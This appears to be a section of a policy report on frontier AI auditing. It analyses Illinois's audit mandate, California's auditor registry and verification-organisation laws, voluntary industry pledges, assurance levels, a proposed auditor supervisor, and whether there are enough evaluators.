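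Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Lawyers disagree about what the auditor checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of all the Act's obligations. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, and DLA Piper (2026) reads the law the same way. On that reading, the auditor does not check whether the developer reported incidents on time or protected whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

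A safety framework is the developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test any models. A developer with a lenient plan could therefore get a more favorable report than a competitor that broke one of its own strict rules.

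The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against, so auditors will at first have to choose their own. The auditor must also have experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier-model safety. Because experience of contracting is enough, an accountancy firm could win the work and hire an existing evaluator for the technical part. This would add firms to the market without necessarily adding specialists.

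The bill treats an auditor as independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the result. It does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, require developers to change auditors periodically, or stop an auditor from reviewing advice it gave earlier. Like AEF-1, it considers only the auditor's ties to the developer under audit, so an evaluator partly owned by Anthropic could still audit OpenAI.

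Auditors get good access on paper. The developer must give them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report must name the staff involved, disclose conflicts of interest, describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may make the permitted redactions even if these officials ask to see the report, so the state may never see a passage that the developer considers a trade secret.

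The bill sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The first reports may therefore appear well after January 2028.

A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest covered company, so bad publicity will probably be a stronger incentive than the fine.

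Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* makes it easier to test models before release. Under its definition of "deploy", a developer does not deploy a model by giving a third party access mainly for evaluation, so it can send an unreleased model to an evaluator without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires.

A federal rule could replace much of this. The engrossed bill lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the bill's. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

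### California: rules for the auditors

California approached the market from the other side. It regulates the people who sell audits but does not require frontier developers to buy them.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A review of whether OpenAI had followed the safety framework that California requires it to publish would probably count, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol probably would not, since it measured what a model could do.

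The law's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though charging a reasonable fee is allowed. It must not audit controls that it materially designed or operated. Staff who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months must not work on the audit, and nobody on the team may discuss a job with the client during the audit. An evaluator in the position of the METR staff member who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have to stop the talks or leave the team.

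An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The signed law omits that rule, so an auditor can start negotiating for such a job the day after finishing the report.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. This should make it easier for large accountancy firms to enter the market, and may give them an advantage over a twenty-person evaluator that has to develop its compliance procedures from scratch.

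The registry will show each auditor's credentials, the laws it audits against and its standard procedures, with trade secrets removed. The audit report goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it. The report must at least state what the auditor failed to assess and where its access was insufficient.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary mark of quality. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods and show that they can assess AI risks. The organizations may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and the company they assess may not control their conclusions. Once designated, they report each year to the agency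 and the legislature on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The framework is modest because no developer has to hire a designated organisation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have had the state publish an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that went well beyond the minimum requirements. The signed law instead asks the agency to look at existing standards and set criteria for the evaluators.

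Developers may still want the mark for use in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending a designation, under which it considers conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and "lapses in cybersecurity". A fault like Irregular's could be grounds for a review.

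### The pledges of September 2026

Two voluntary pledges made that month could also bring in outside assessors. The White House accord provides for an external auditor at the companies that signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. If a company breaks either pledge, its competitors and the public have little recourse. The accord would probably not count as an equivalent federal rule in Illinois, because it is voluntary and does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

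Embedded evaluators could learn much more than a team with three weeks of API access, such as which tests a developer dropped or how its managers reacted to a bad result. But embedding would also make it harder for an evaluator to serve several clients. Someone who spends a year inside OpenAI learns so much about its plans that Anthropic would be unlikely to let the same person in the following month. An evaluator with a non-exclusive contract may therefore have staff who are, in practice, each tied to one developer. Comparisons would then depend on its separate teams using the same methods and on a report that reveals neither company's secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum's demand that each company host several evaluators would help with independence but require more people.

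None of the state audit or registration duties has begun, and there is no direct evidence of how any of these rules affects the market. All the effects in the table are inferences from the rules' wording and from experience in other industries.

| Rule or pledge | Comparability (inferred) | Independence (inferred) | Concentration (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Little change, since evaluators choose their own tasks | Some gain, although the developer picks the evaluator | More work for the existing few; the search exception relieves shortages |
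| Illinois SB 315 | Weak, because each developer is measured against its own plan | Some gain from banning shared ownership and result-based fees | New firms may enter but hire the same specialists |
| California AB 1405 | Small gain from published procedures | Clear gain on job talks and self-review | Favours accountants and firms that can afford compliance |
| California SB 813 | Possible gain if the criteria favour common methods | Depends on criteria not yet written | Early designations could become an advantage |
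| White House accord | None without a common standard | Weak if each company picks its auditor | More demand for the best-known names |
| Embedded evaluators | Better evidence on each company, harder comparisons | Closer access, but also closer personal ties | Ties up scarce staff |

### How much confidence an audit should give

An "audit" required by law can mean anything from a few weeks of reading documents to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The cost figures are the researchers' rough estimates.

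| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape notice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal information about it | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least some months | Part of the models' internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
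| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing", a paper from January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. At the time, it considered AAL-3 very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible.

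The levels address "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. An auditor may find that a company's best-known chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal model with fewer safeguards. A correct finding may also be out of date a month later because engineers have changed a filter. At AAL-1, the auditor can rule out few such errors. At AAL-2, it reruns a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff about how they really make decisions, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use.

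SB 315 does not specify an assurance level. One auditor could arguably satisfy the law at something like AAL-1 by comparing a developer's plan with its paperwork, while another might spend months interviewing staff and rerunning tests. Both might conclude that the developer had "substantially complied". Illinois could make the reports far easier to compare by requiring each to state its level, which would add almost no work.

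The higher levels also need a larger market. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors assess one company, and somebody other than the company pays them. AAL-4 calls for independent teams with "no shared dependencies", a requirement they could not meet if they all rented their test networks from one supplier.

### A supervisor for the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that registers firms auditing listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. As a private body, it could pay more than a government salary, which would help it compete with developers for staff. Government approval would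 give its standards legal weight.

The proposed body would accredit auditors, with separate endorsements for subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, and could withdraw the accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access. Many of the seats on its board would go to people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single government could take control.

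Under California's AB 1405, the agency that runs the state's auditor registry may investigate complaints and remove auditors, but the law does not provide for routine inspections. Environmental auditors in Gujarat also needed certificates, but their reports became more accurate only under reforms that included rechecks. This is a reason to fund inspections before elaborate entry requirements.

A supervisor would add a risk, because its single standard could give every evaluator the same blind spot. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit but letting the methods vary, which should reduce this risk. The supervisor could also check that evaluators use different tests.

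### Whether there are enough evaluators

The number of people a mandate needs depends on how many developers it covers and how deep the work goes. Let D be the number of developers, a the staff weeks for each annual audit, t the number of outside tests per developer each year, and w the staff weeks per test. The total is

D × (a + t × w)

No public source gives these numbers, so the estimate assumes that six developers meet the Illinois thresholds and that a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and works 46 weeks. If staff account for the whole cost of an audit, the $450,000 midpoint for AAL-1 pays for 69 staff weeks, and $1 million for AAL-2 pays for about 153. The estimate also assumes that an outside test takes four people three weeks, or 12 staff weeks. Each developer is assumed to release four models a year and have each one tested on three subjects, which makes 12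 tests a year for each developer.

| Scenario | Developers | Weeks per audit | Tests per developer | Total staff weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit only, AAL-1 | 6 | 69 | 0 | 414 | 9 |
| Annual audit only, AAL-2 | 6 | 153 | 0 | 918 | 20 |
| AAL-2 audit and outside tests | 6 | 153 | 12 | 1,782 | 39 |
| Wider coverage and more releases | 10 | 153 | 24 | 4,410 | 96 |

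METR, Apollo Research and Irregular together have roughly 71 to 105 staff, based on the figures given earlier. UK AISI is larger, but a British public institute is unlikely to carry out compliance audits for Illinois. If a third of the private evaluators' staff are free for client work at any time, while the rest build tests, do research or run the organisations, that is 24 to 35 people.

On these assumptions, there are enough people to do the Illinois audits, but too few if they also have to test every important release, and the shortage becomes severe if coverage widens. Embedding two evaluators at each of six developers would take another 12 people, bringing the third scenario to 51. Timing adds to the shortage because the Illinois duty starts on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. If all six wanted their AAL-2 audits done in the first half of 2028, the audits would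 need 40 people during those months instead of 20.

The estimate is most sensitive to the share of staff who are free. If half are free, supply rises to between 36 and 53 people, which might just cover the third scenario. Accountants and lawyers could also take over much of the work on internal controls, leaving the specialists to run tests. But the total doesn't show shortages in particular subjects, such as virology.

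### When rules shrink the market or outrun it

Every entry requirement keeps out some bad auditors and some good ones, and it burdens small organisations the most. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis. The estimate is for the July 2025 draft, so the signed law may cost more or less. AB 1405 lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A fee of $150,000 would take between a quarter and a half of what an AAL-1 audit earns. With 500 auditors, the fee would be $10,000 to $20,000. The agency could avoid much of the harm to small auditors by charging in proportion to income.

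Established firms can also influence the requirements. SB 813 directs the agency to consult AI auditors and to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge is useful, but developers would be helping to decide who is qualified to judge them, and existing evaluators could recommend criteria that match their own qualifications. For example, a rule requiring five years' experience of frontier testing would exclude almost everyone outside today's small group of evaluators. A practical test would be fairer. The agency could give applicants a model with known flaws and count how many they find.

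Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. She warned that a registry without such standards would produce inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Her point about standards is hard to dispute. Customers may also well mistake a registration number for a guarantee of quality, even though the law requires a notice that the state does not endorse any auditor. But the registry does not open until 2029, which leaves some time to develop standards, and waiting for perfect ones would leave auditors without even a rule against negotiating a job with their client.

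Mandatory demand is probably the greater danger. When a law makes every company buy an audit and few competent people can provide one, prices may rise until new specialists arrive, or new firms may offer something cheaper that still satisfies the law. The second happened in Gujarat, where audits were cheap. It could also happen under SB 315, because a developer that only wants a compliant document has little reason to pay for AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting, and they want regular public figures on how many audits the field can handle.

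Good evaluators may also refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits. An evaluator with $10 million in the bank could not survive a suit from a developer whose share price fell after a harsh report, or from victims of a hazard the evaluator had missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour to protect auditors who follow good practice and act in good faith. It would have to be narrow, because victims would have no remedy if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable.

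Phasing in the requirements would reduce the risk of a shortage of auditors. Illinois could accept AAL-1 in the first year, raise the minimum once enough auditors had passed an inspection, and spread the developers' deadlines across the year. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy for health or defence before requiring them of every developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting new staff from universities, where graduate students and researchers already have many of the technical skills. Recruits without accreditation could begin with limited technical tasks under a more experienced lead auditor, who would remain responsible for the result. This would train them and add capacity.
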